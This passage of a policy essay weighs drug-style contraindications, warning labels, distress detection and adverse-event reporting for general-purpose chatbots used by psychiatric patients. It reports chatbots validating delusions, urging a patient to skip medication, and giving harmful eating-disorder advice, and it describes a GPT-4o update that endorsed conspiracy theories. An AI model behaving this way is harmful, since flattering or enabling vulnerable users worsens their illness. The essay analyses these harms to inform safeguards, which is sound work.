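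Such a plan might have suited the 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026). Six weeks into treatment for a first psychotic episode, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His doctors already knew his diagnosis, so they could have asked about his chatbot use.

### Suicidal crisis

The main evidence about people in suicidal crisis concerns what chatbots write to them. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports that replies from general-purpose models vary and that some depart from established principles of suicide prevention. In *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots*, which offers professional judgements about risk rather than measurements of it, mental health practitioners were more willing to recommend chatbots for stress or sleep problems than for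 suicidal intent.

Some evidence points the other way. Participants in *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, a small feasibility study of acute psychiatric scenarios, generally found the chatbot helpful and its advice appropriate. But two who had a psychosis scenario doubted that it would suit patients with psychosis, because paranoia might stop them from trusting the advice.

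An absolute contraindication could do harm. If a chatbot ended the conversation as soon as someone mentioned suicide, that person might lose the quickest way to reach a crisis line. deprexis can exclude people in acute danger because its instructions direct them to immediate care. A general-purpose chatbot needs a similar instruction to direct people to care more than it needs an exclusion.

### Obsessive-compulsive disorder and eating disorders

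People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often seek reassurance, for example by asking repeatedly whether they could have hurt someone by accident. The answer briefly relieves their anxiety, and the relief makes them more likely to ask again. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* applies this account to chatbots, which answer quickly and agreeably however often someone asks. It proposes six strategies for therapists, including a gradual reduction in reassurance, but nobody has yet tested them.

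Each reply may be sensible, and any harm comes from repeated requests. This may be why simulated users with OCD drew the least concerning replies in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. A tester who rates replies for dangerous content could easily miss this harm.

There is little direct evidence. *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* found in interviews that search engines, social media and similar technologies enabled checking and reassurance seeking. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes one person who used AI for reassurance. The risk seems to come from asking repeatedly about the same fear, so a person with OCD has little reason to avoid using a chatbot to write a cover letter.

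The evidence on chatbots and eating disorders conflicts. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* describes a chatbot that had been tested in randomised trials but that its operators suspended in 2023 for giving harmful advice on eating disorders. It also warns about companions that give feedback based only on calorie counts. Yet in a trial cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, eating disorder symptoms fell more among people who used Therabot, a chatbot that specialists had built for mental health care, than among people on a waiting list. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* cites a study in which ChatGPT-5 recognised eating disorders in written cases and recommended suitable treatment more consistently than clinicians did.

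Bupropion is unsafe for a patient with bulimia whatever she takes it for. A chatbot's risk to her depends greatly on whether she asks for a 600-calorie meal plan or for help finding a therapist, so the sensible warning is about diet plans and calorie targets.

### Minors and people with dementia

Minors are the easiest group to define, but there is little evidence about age itself. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a Mexican study in which young people who used generative AI more were less satisfied with their bodies, and a study of 600 Pakistani students that linked AI-generated content to lower self-esteem. Both findings are correlations, so the dissatisfaction and low self-esteem may have come first. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) used ten invented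 teenagers, and experiments like it examine the chatbots' replies, not what real teenagers do with them.

It is also unclear what the age limit should be. Psychosis most often begins between the late teens and early twenties, so a limit of 18 would end while that risk was rising. When advisers to the FDA discussed AI therapy devices in November 2025, the question about children and adolescents covered everyone up to 21. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers wanted developers to design such devices separately for each age group. This implies different settings for a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old, which a single contraindication cannot provide.

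Dementia can impair memory and judgement, so someone who has it may be unable to spot a chatbot's wrong answer, or may forget a warning minutes after reading it. This concern is inferred from the symptoms, so under the FDA's standard it is a theoretical possibility and cannot support a contraindication without data. It is still a good reason for a relative or carer to check what the chatbot has advised about medicines or money.

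### Harmless replies that patients may read differently

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that a reply suited to most people can be dangerous for some psychiatric patients. The continuation to which a language model assigns the highest probability tends to suit the most likely reader. Suppose someone types that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or go into hiding would be sensible for most people who write this, but it would confirm the delusion of a man with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia.

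A chatbot that recognised the delusion would still have to decide what to write. Psychiatrists generally reject playing along with a delusion, but they might acknowledge the man's fear, challenge his belief, or steer him towards another subject. The right choice depends on how much he trusts the psychiatrist and how distressed he is that day.

More training data would help, but Garcia and colleagues think it could never cover every case. They cite 227 possible combinations of symptoms in major depression alone, and a patient's circumstances matter too. Their example is a patient who becomes paranoid when her routine is disrupted. Snow has closed the only shop, she fears running out of medication, and her partner is stuck at work. Advice to call her partner would be reasonable in general but might make her feel more alone. Constant monitoring could supply the missing facts, but it would seriously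 invade her privacy and might frighten a paranoid patient.

The argument shows that some mismatch will remain, but not how large it will be. Training changes which reply is most likely. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge delusional ideas. Many of the worst replies on record, such as praise for a delusion, would also alarm an ordinary reader. Human therapists misjudge patients too. Garcia and colleagues do not want to keep all patients away from chatbots, and point out that the woman in the snow could not have seen a therapist either.

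Their remedy, dynamic contextual certification, would approve a chatbot for one use in one setting at a time. In the first phase, clinicians would closely supervise low-risk use, such as support for patients with mild depression, and log the conversations. The second phase would extend the trial to a related group, perhaps people with both depression and anxiety, with new tests because the earlier results might not apply to them. In the third, the chatbot could be used more widely, including through direct sale to the public, but only for combinations of use and setting that had passed. The fourth phase would be continuous monitoring. A major update would prompt a new evaluation, and evidence of harm could end the approval.

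A drug gains new indications in much the same way. The scheme requires the company to show that each use is safe, whereas contraindications allow a use until someone shows that it is harmful. Certification is the better starting point for a new psychiatric product, but it comes too late for ChatGPT. People already use ChatGPT for many purposes, and a regulator would have to suspend those uses during testing.

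Garcia and colleagues consider the objection that such caution would delay help for many people to protect a few. They reply that about 23% of Americans have some form of mental illness, though they accept that only some of them would misread a chatbot's replies. They also argue that rare but severe harms justify strong precautions. This second argument holds only if the precautions prevent more harm than the delay causes.

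### A specimen label

Here is a short label for a general-purpose chatbot, with the support for each line.

| Specimen wording | Support |
|---|---|
| **Contraindications:** None. | No diagnosis or age group meets the FDA's test |
| **Boxed warning:** Long conversations may strengthen delusions or mania. If you or your family notice signs of either, stop discussing those ideas with the chatbot and contact a doctor. | Good enough for a warning: clinic records, chat logs and case reports. Size of the risk unknown |
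| **Previous reaction:** If a chatbot has fed a delusion before, agree limits with your doctor before using one again. | Reasonable, but rests on individual cases |
| **Suicidal thoughts:** This is not a crisis service. Contact a crisis line or emergency services. | Partial: replies vary in quality, effect on deaths unknown |
| **OCD:** Do not keep asking for reassurance about the same fear. | Partial: well understood between people, little direct evidence for chatbots |
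| **Eating disorders:** Do not ask for calorie targets or weight-loss plans. | Partial: harmful advice documented, some contrary results |
| **Sleep:** Stop for the night if the conversation is keeping you awake. | Partial: lost sleep is a known risk in some illnesses, the chatbot's part is unproven |
| **Under 18:** Use the settings for your age. | Weak for age itself |
| **Dementia:** Ask a relative or carer to check advice about medicines or money. | Inferred from the symptoms |

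The boxed warning is the most debatable line. To judge whether a drug causes a harm, the FDA considers factors such as how often people report it, whether it increases with dose, and what happens when patients stop taking the drug. For chatbots and delusions, there are many reports, an apparent link with heavy use, and some informal dechallenges (cases in which people stopped using the chatbot), but no controlled trial. That evidence seems enough for a warning, and a box is appropriate because the harm is serious and people can reduce the risk by changing how they use the chatbot.

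The line about a previous reaction comes closest to a true contraindication. An older edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations lists continued use of a drug after an unacceptably hazardous reaction among the situations a label should rule out. A drug allergy is similar, since the danger is clear from the patient's own history and no one has to estimate the risk for everyone with a given diagnosis.

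Most lines include an action because the FDA tells companies to avoid empty phrases such as "use with caution". The agency also discourages vague terms such as "rare", but a chatbot label could not replace them with numbers. The FDA's advisers wanted some similar content, including overuse warnings and crisis information, on the label of a hypothetical prescription AI therapy device for adults with diagnosed depression.

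### Do warnings change what people do?

The boxed warning on antidepressants shows that a label can change behaviour, perhaps in ways the FDA did not want. In October 2003 the FDA warned that the drugs might be linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in under-18s. It announced a boxed warning in 2004, required one from January 2005, and extended it to people under 25 in 2007.

Randomised trials supported the decision. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* reports that children and adolescents on antidepressants had 1.95 times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). The FDA's reviewers drew on 295 trials and found five extra cases per thousand people aged 18 to 24 treated, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*. These figures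 cover suicidal thoughts and behaviour and do not show a rise in deaths.

The FDA hoped its warnings would lead doctors to watch young patients more closely, but many doctors may have treated fewer of them instead. The systematic review *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) found 34 studies and judged 11 of them designed well enough to rely on. The Hospitalist summarises the results as a 20–40% fall in visits to doctors for depression, a 20–50% fall in antidepressant use, and an abrupt rise in suicides and in poisonings with psychiatric drugs.

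Other researchers reject the conclusion that the warning caused deaths. *Duty to Warn* argues that the warning was justified and did not increase suicidality among the young. The warning's critics rely heavily on ecological studies, which compare trends across whole populations and so cannot show whether the young people who died were the ones who had gone without treatment. Their best evidence is the timing, because a sudden change just after a warning is harder to attribute to other causes than a slow one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a weak argument when it points out that suicide among 10- to 14-year-olds has tripled since 2001–2005, because too much else changed in those two decades.

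The dispute continues, and ColumbiaDoctors' *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants* still described the boxed warning as current in April 2026. The FDA has withdrawn other warnings after better evidence became available. In 2016 it removed a separate boxed warning about bupropion's psychiatric side effects, after a large trial found no increase in serious psychiatric side effects even among people with a psychiatric history. In January 2026 it asked makers of the GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts, according to *FDA Issues Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning From GLP-1 RAs* (Kuntz, 2026). A mistaken warning on a chatbot could also be removed, but only if somebody ran the studies.

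The antidepressant warning was aimed mainly at doctors, while a chatbot's warning would mostly reach users directly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, tested one on 768 college students. Each student read a description of an imaginary university chatbot, and half were also told that it could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care. Those students were more aware of the chatbot's limits than the others by 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect.

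That result is less impressive because the students had just read about those limits. Students who were more aware of them were less inclined to over-rely on the chatbot and more willing to seek professional help. But they were answering a questionnaire about an imagined situation, which doesn't show how someone would act when alone at 2 a.m. with a chatbot they had trusted for months.

### Objections

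Some people will find a label that names psychiatric diagnoses stigmatising. Drug labels name them too, but a doctor applies those in private, whereas a chatbot's warning might appear on a screen at work. Naming diagnoses could also discourage honesty, because users who fear being excluded may hide an illness. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that students valued chatbots partly for their anonymity. It is better to describe behaviour that anyone can recognise, such as asking the same question repeatedly or staying up all night to talk. The specimen label does this only in part, because people with OCD need to know that the line about reassurance applies to them.

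A more serious objection is that warnings could take support away from people who have no other source of it. In the same survey, the reasons for using chatbots matched familiar barriers to care, including cost and limited access, and bad experiences were uncommon. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* found people with OCD and eating disorders already using ChatGPT to manage their symptoms. Some of them may well benefit, although feeling helped does not prove that they are getting better.

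Suppose, using invented numbers, a million vulnerable people use a chatbot, which seriously harms 1,000 of them and gives 20,000 some help they could not get elsewhere. If a warning makes a random fifth of the users stop, it prevents 200 harms and takes help away from 4,000 people. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how bad the harms are and how much the help matters. A warning that changed only the dangerous kind of use could prevent the same 200 harms while taking help away from far fewer people. This is the main argument for warning about particular uses rather than excluding whole groups.

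The last objection is that nobody will read the label, which is probably true if it is buried in a settings menu. A reminder during a long conversation would appear when it is relevant. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest prompts to take a break or go to sleep, and the FDA's advisers discussed automated reminders of what a therapy device is for. Some laws already require similar notices. Even a well-timed reminder may fail with someone who is convinced that the chatbot has chosen him for a mission, so the label also has to reach families and clinicians. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask psychiatric patients about AI use, and a one-page label would give them specific things to ask about. This would not help people who never see a clinician, and the company would still need a way to tell which users were at risk.

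## Who would enforce a contraindication when nobody prescribes the chatbot?

A gatekeeper is a person or mechanism that decides whether a particular user may have a product. For a prescription drug, the gatekeeper is mainly the doctor, who asks about the patient's history and can choose another drug if the first is unsuitable. The doctor also diagnoses patients, so bupropion's contraindication for bulimia can protect a woman who does not know she has the disorder. At the next appointment, the doctor can check how she is doing.

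Someone who opens a chatbot gets none of this. A company could try to replace parts of it, for example with questions at sign-up or software that screens for signs of distress. Medicine has long used similar compromises, and courts have had to decide who owes the patient a warning when no doctor is involved.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

American companies generally have to warn users about the dangers of their products. The learned intermediary doctrine makes an exception for prescription drugs by letting the drug company warn the doctor instead. In *The Learned Intermediary Rule*, the law firm Reed Smith finds support for the doctrine in every state.

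The Fifth Circuit's 1974 decision in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* explains the reasoning and its limits. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine. About two weeks later she developed polio, which left her paralysed from the waist down. Wyeth had enclosed a warning with every vial. The nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents.

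The court accepted that a company normally needs to warn only the doctor, because the doctor makes "an individualized medical judgment" about each patient. But nobody had made that judgment for Anita, and Wyeth had reason to know that clinics gave the vaccine to everyone who came. Wyeth therefore had to warn her parents or make sure that somebody else did.

The New Jersey Supreme Court later went further in *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999), holding that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can owe them a warning too. Doctors had fitted the contraceptive implant Norplant, but Wyeth had advertised it to women on television and in magazines. One traditional reason for the doctrine was that drug companies had no good way to reach patients, and Wyeth's advertising disproved that. A chatbot company has even less of an excuse, since it can warn users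 during a conversation.

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, apply the doctrine to AI. If the software advises a doctor, who then decides, its developer may still be able to rely on the exception. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, the exception does not apply because there is no intermediary. They consider it unsettled which theory of liability would apply instead. Users are already bringing such claims. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a lawsuit in which a user named Winters accuses OpenAI of failure to warn, among other things, after a massive pulmonary embolism. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's advice led to prolonged immobility.

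Chatbot companies might also use an argument from *Reyes*. The court discussed Texas cases in which a warning about a very rare allergy would have been useless because people did not know they had it. Many vulnerable chatbot users similarly do not know they are vulnerable. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis appeared to worsen with chatbot use were in their first episode. However, a warning can describe signs that a user or relative might notice without a diagnosis, such as several nights without sleep.

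When a company gave no warning, the *Reyes* court presumed that the consumer would have read and followed one, unless the evidence showed otherwise. This makes sense as a rule about who has to prove what, but it overstates how often people read and follow labels.

### Medicines with weaker gatekeepers

Over-the-counter drugs depend on the label to warn people who shouldn't take them. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) cites a study in which only 42% of people said they read the whole label when they first took a medicine. Those who do read it usually understand each statement but have difficulty applying all of them to themselves.

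People can understand a drug's label and still be wrong about whether the drug is suitable for them, as studies of lovastatin showed. A company wanted to sell this cholesterol drug without a prescription. In a comprehension study, about 90% of participants understood individual warnings, such as those about pregnancy and liver disease. In another study, people decided for themselves whether the drug was suitable. Of the 209 who believed they could start it immediately, FDA reviewers found only 3 who were correct on every criterion. The criteria were of six kinds, including age, cholesterol level and other medicines. If people had got each one right 90% of the time, independently, about 53% would have got all six right (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Many of the mistakes may have been harmless.

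Some countries require a pharmacist's involvement in the sale of certain non-prescription drugs. In Australia, people can buy a salbutamol inhaler for asthma without a prescription, but a pharmacist has to take part in the sale and can refuse it. The pharmacist usually knows less about the customer than a doctor would, but knows enough to ask a few questions and notice an odd answer.

A newer American approach uses software. The FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) lets a company sell certain drugs without a prescription if customers first complete an extra step. The FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product* gives a questionnaire as an example of such a step, and says the agency had not yet approved any drug under the rule.

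In the best test so far, 1,196 people used a web application to find out whether they qualified for rosuvastatin, another cholesterol drug. Healio's *Web app can help patients determine if they qualify for a statin* (2024) reports that 90.7% reached the same answer as a clinician. This is hard to compare with the much worse lovastatin result, because the two studies measured different things and the application calculated each person's cardiovascular risk for them. The participants were also unusually well placed to use it, since only 4.1% had limited literacy, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024).

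The acne drug isotretinoin has much stricter controls because it causes major birth defects in an estimated 20–35% of exposed foetuses. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* explains that the US programme, iPLEDGE, requires prescribers, pharmacies, wholesalers and patients to register in a single database. A woman who could become pregnant must have negative pregnancy tests before treatment, use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex, and take another test every month.

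Pregnancies still happen under iPLEDGE, the compulsory US programme. Brzeziński, Feszak and colleagues (2025), in *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment*, cite more than 4,600 reported between 2006 and 2017, with the annual rate settling at 0.3–0.5%. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* gives a rate of 0.31–0.62% of users for Canada's voluntary programme. The figures come from different methods, so compulsion may still have some benefit, but any benefit looks small. Brzeziński and colleagues found no pregnancies among their own 569 Polish patients, but by the rule of three that is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%, similar to the US rate.

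Strict controls also inconvenience everyone they cover. The FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* describes changes that the agency approved in February 2026 to reduce the burden on patients, prescribers and pharmacies. A company would find a similar program harder to run for a chatbot, because a laboratory can test for pregnancy but not for a tendency to develop delusions.

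### Questions at sign-up and age checks

The easiest substitute for a prescriber is a sign-up questionnaire that would ask new users about conditions such as bipolar disorder and use their answers to adjust the chatbot's settings. None of the large general-purpose chatbots is known to do this. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 chatbots built for mental health and reports that companies and researchers often begin by explaining what the chatbot is for.

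The rosuvastatin trial is encouraging about questionnaires in general, but it provides little evidence about this one. People can look up a cholesterol result, whereas a person becoming manic may feel better than ever and answer every question sincerely but wrongly. Other people would lie to avoid restrictions. The FDA has a similar concern about isotretinoin, and in its *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* it tells prescribers who rely on home pregnancy tests to take steps against falsified results. Answers also go out of date, because a user who was well when answering may become ill months later.

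Age is easier to check than mental health. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the age checks that California plans to accept under its new chatbot law. A phone's operating system can ask for the user's age at account setup, then pass the user's age bracket to each app. For browser users, the company could estimate age from a photo of the face, check a government ID, or use a cryptographic method that reveals only whether someone is a minor. A simple declaration of age would not be enough under the proposed rules.

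Companies acted before these rules took effect. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as the times of day they use it. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can correct the error with a selfie.

Software that estimates age from a face is reasonably good at telling a child from a middle-aged adult, but poor near the legal age limit. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024, even good ones were wrong by about three years on average, which is enough to confuse a 16-year-old with a 19-year-old. Even a perfect age check would not screen out adults with a contraindication, such as a 20-year-old at the start of a psychotic illness.

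### Detecting distress during a conversation

Detection during a conversation comes closest to a doctor's follow-up, because it can pick up a change in the user since they signed up. Typically, a second program reads the conversation and, if it finds signs of danger, applies a label that triggers a response. In one system that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, a high-risk topic switches the user from ChatGPT to pre-written replies with crisis numbers. Another system deliberately flags too many messages and sends them to human reviewers. The review also found failures, including missed suicidal thoughts.

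General-purpose chatbots have some of this too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes automated monitoring for self-harm, referrals to local helplines and occasional suggestions to take a break. Anthropic runs a detector on Claude that displays crisis resources.

In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for eight kinds of problem on 100 invented conversations between users and an AI therapist. The detector found every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms in that category. It was worse at spotting the AI therapist's mistakes, and caught 74% of the conversations in which the therapist responded badly to self-harm.

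These are good results for a small test, but none of the eight categories covered delusions or mania. Clinicians also wrote the conversations to contain plenty of risk, and about a fifth included signs of self-harm by the user. Only about 80 conversations had no such signs, so even with a perfect score, the real false-alarm rate could be nearly 5%. Among a million users, that would be up to 50,000 false alarms.

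### Most alarms would be false

Even a detector that performs well would produce mostly false alarms if few users are at risk. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 are in the risk group, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate for possible psychosis or mania. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the people at risk. Its specificity is 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For a million users, the results are:

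| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flags, about 6%, are correct. People who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 1,400 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. In a test where a fifth of the conversations were risky, about 96% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its specificity would have to rise to about 99.94% for half the flags among the million users to be correct.

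Repeated checks make this worse. If the detector checked everyone weekly and its mistakes were independent, about 41% of the people not at risk would get at least one false flag in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, perhaps because they write horror stories. Fewer people would then be affected, but some of them would be very annoyed.

Whether 6% is acceptable depends on how the chatbot responds to a flag. There are about 16 wrong flags for each right one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person at risk more than 16 times as much as it harms a person flagged by mistake. A suggestion to take a break could easily meet that standard, because it would irritate someone flagged by mistake for only a few seconds. Showing such messages too often would still be unwise, since people learn to ignore them.

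Refusing service would be much harder to justify. Nearly 10,000 people would lose a tool they might need for work or study, to exclude 630 who could open a different chatbot. Some of those 630 would also lose a route to a crisis line.

A chatbot could refuse some requests without cutting off the user, just as a pharmacist can refuse one dangerous prescription and go on serving the patient. For example, it could decline to develop a theory that a neighbour is plotting against the user but still help with a cover letter. A novelist flagged by mistake would then lose some help with a story, which is irritating but tolerable.

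### Telling another person

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which can alert somebody who knows the user. It extends the alerts that OpenAI already sent to parents with linked teenage accounts. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained staff then review the case, which they aim to do in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason but no details of the chat. The feature works only with personal accounts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

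Human review should improve accuracy a great deal. If reviewers approved 90% of the correct flags in the table and 5% of the wrong ones, they would send about 567 justified alerts and 500 unjustified ones, so just over half would be right. But reviewing flags for everyone would be expensive. With 900 million weekly users, the detector in the example would produce about 9.6 million flags a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 20,000 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its team as small, so it must be reviewing far fewer cases, partly because the feature is optional and covers only self-harm.

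Being optional is also the feature's main weakness. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports on a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and hid them from her therapist, parents and best friend before her death. An alert might have reached one of them, but someone determined to keep a secret may never nominate a contact. A man who believes his family is plotting against him is even less likely to nominate one, and he could remove the contact at any time. For some teenagers, an alert to a parent could make a bad situation at home worse. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how often alerts are correct or lead to help.

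Etkin and Joralemon recommend that clinicians briefly ask at intake whether the patient has used a chatbot for advice on medicines or symptoms. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. Patients often don't volunteer that they use chatbots. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29% had never had a patient mention using AI.

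A psychiatrist would need to ask about more than medical advice, for example whether the patient talks to a chatbot at night and what it says about the patient's beliefs. Asking restores some of the prescriber's role, since the psychiatrist knows the patient's history and can suggest an alternative. Etkin and Joralemon think courts may eventually treat a failure to ask as malpractice, which would give doctors a strong incentive to do it. They present no trial showing that asking prevents harm.

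### Privacy and discrimination

A company that infers a psychiatric condition from someone's conversations in effect creates a medical record about a person who never asked to be examined. Hackers could steal that record, or a court could order the company to hand it over. With the numbers above, about 94% of these records would also be wrong.

One reply is that the company already holds the conversation, which may reveal far more than a label. The company could also delete the label after using it to choose a response, which would reduce the danger of leaks but make it harder to check later whether the detector had worked. Deletion would not help with users who say less because they know software is looking for signs of illness. Some people would move to a service with no safeguards. Asking for consent is the best answer to this objection, so there is a good case for making alerts to other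 people optional for adults, even though some of those most at risk will decline.

The discrimination objection is strongest when the company restricts access. In many countries, refusing someone a service because of a psychiatric condition can break disability law. Detectors may also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. A detector trained on little religious language might flag an ordinary account of hearing God as a symptom, and one trained mainly on American English might misclassify idioms from elsewhere. If a detector's specificity were 97% for one group and 99% for another, people who were not at risk would be three times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

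Defenders of detection can reply that the chatbot should respond to what is happening in the conversation without diagnosing the user. Everyone who asked for help with a 600-calorie diet would get the same answer. Companies could also measure error rates for different groups and publish them. Doing nothing would also affect people unequally, since the resulting harm falls mainly on those who are ill.

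These replies work well for gentle responses but are less convincing for a lockout, because a rule about delusional conversations will mostly affect people with psychosis even if it never mentions the diagnosis. Doctors also treat patients differently because of their illnesses, but a doctor who rules out bupropion can prescribe something else at the same appointment. A chatbot company that locks someone out usually has no other care to offer.

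## What would an adverse event report on a chatbot contain, and who would file it?

A valid report on a medicine needs four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. These requirements are minimal, so people can report early and add details later. But if any element is missing, an investigator has little to follow up.

A chatbot report could use the same elements. The table lists them for Ms. A, the 26-year-old woman in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) who believed that she could communicate with her dead brother.

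| Element | In a drug report | In a chatbot report | Ms. A's first episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Patient, relative, clinician or company | The same people | Her doctors |
| Patient | Age, sex, illnesses, other medicines | Also recent sleep, drug use and hours spent with the chatbot | Aged 26; depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder; an antidepressant and a stimulant; very little sleep |
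| Product | Name, dose, dates, batch number | Model version, instructions, memory, settings, dates | ChatGPT running GPT-4o; memory and settings not stated |
| Event | The reaction and its outcome | What happened to the person and, separately, what the chatbot wrote | Delusions and agitation; seven days in hospital; full recovery from the delusions. The chatbot told her she was not crazy |

Someone other than the user will often file the report, because a patient can see a rash but may not recognise their own delusion. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents learned about her chatbot use only after they confiscated her phone. They found thousands of messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. A reporting form therefore has to work for relatives, who may know the person well but know nothing about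 the software.

A patient can be "identifiable" without being named. Initials and an age can be enough to establish that the person is real and to spot a second report about them. Chatbots add a complication because the person harmed may never have used the product. If a man attacks a neighbour after a chatbot has supported his belief in a plot, the form needs separate sections for him and the neighbour.

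A report should also distinguish harm from a near miss, such as when a chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a medicine and the user ignores it. Near misses are common in other fields, and reports of them are useful. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A chatbot registry should accept near misses but count them separately, because otherwise a few users who collect alarming screenshots could make a product appear to be injuring people.

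### Which chatbot was it?

The product is the hardest element to record. A drug's name, dose and batch number identify a tablet quite precisely, but "ChatGPT" could mean any of several models, and a model can be updated under the same name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). A report that gives the product as "GPT-4o, April 2025" could refer to either of two versions that behaved quite differently.

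The model is only part of the product. Companies normally give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, so two apps that run on the same model can behave differently. Memory from earlier conversations and the user's own settings, such as a request for a particular personality, can also affect a reply.

Even a psychiatrist who has the conversation may be unable to reconstruct all this. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a man in his thirties gave his doctors a long transcript. He never asked the chatbot in that transcript to be so supportive, but he could have done so in a separate chat that the doctors did not have.

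The company is much better placed to fill in these fields. If a user pressed a "report harm" button, the software could attach the model version, the date and the settings, then issue a reference number for the user to give to a doctor. The user could decide whether to include the conversation. The model version would be useful only if the company also kept a record of what changed in each version.

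Good treatment can erase evidence. The 19-year-old with the limited response to medication used a chatbot, "Noah", that encouraged him to skip doses. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas agreed a safety plan with him that included deleting his chat history and turning off the chatbot's memory. That was a sensible way to break the pattern, but anyone who might file a report should save a copy of the chats first.

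Reporters also need a shared vocabulary. MedDRA, the medical dictionary for drug reports, could classify Ms. A's delusions, but it lacks detailed terms for chatbot behaviour. A relative might write that the chatbot "egged her on" and a psychiatrist might write "sycophancy", so a search for either phrase would miss the other report.

Medical device reports offer a partial model, because they can have one code for the patient's injury and another for the fault in the device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a system with 27 broad categories of device problem, but a single category covers all software, including AI, which is too coarse for chatbots. Because of poor coding, *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* had to adapt its searches to each regulator's terminology and check many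 records by hand. Automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace the manual checks.

A chatbot vocabulary could start with perhaps a dozen behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, discouraging treatment, describing a method of suicide, or failing to respond to a crisis. Each report would have at least one code for the chatbot's behaviour and one for the person's condition. An analyst could then search for every case in which a chatbot discouraged treatment, whether the person had psychosis or diabetes.

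### Compulsory and voluntary reports

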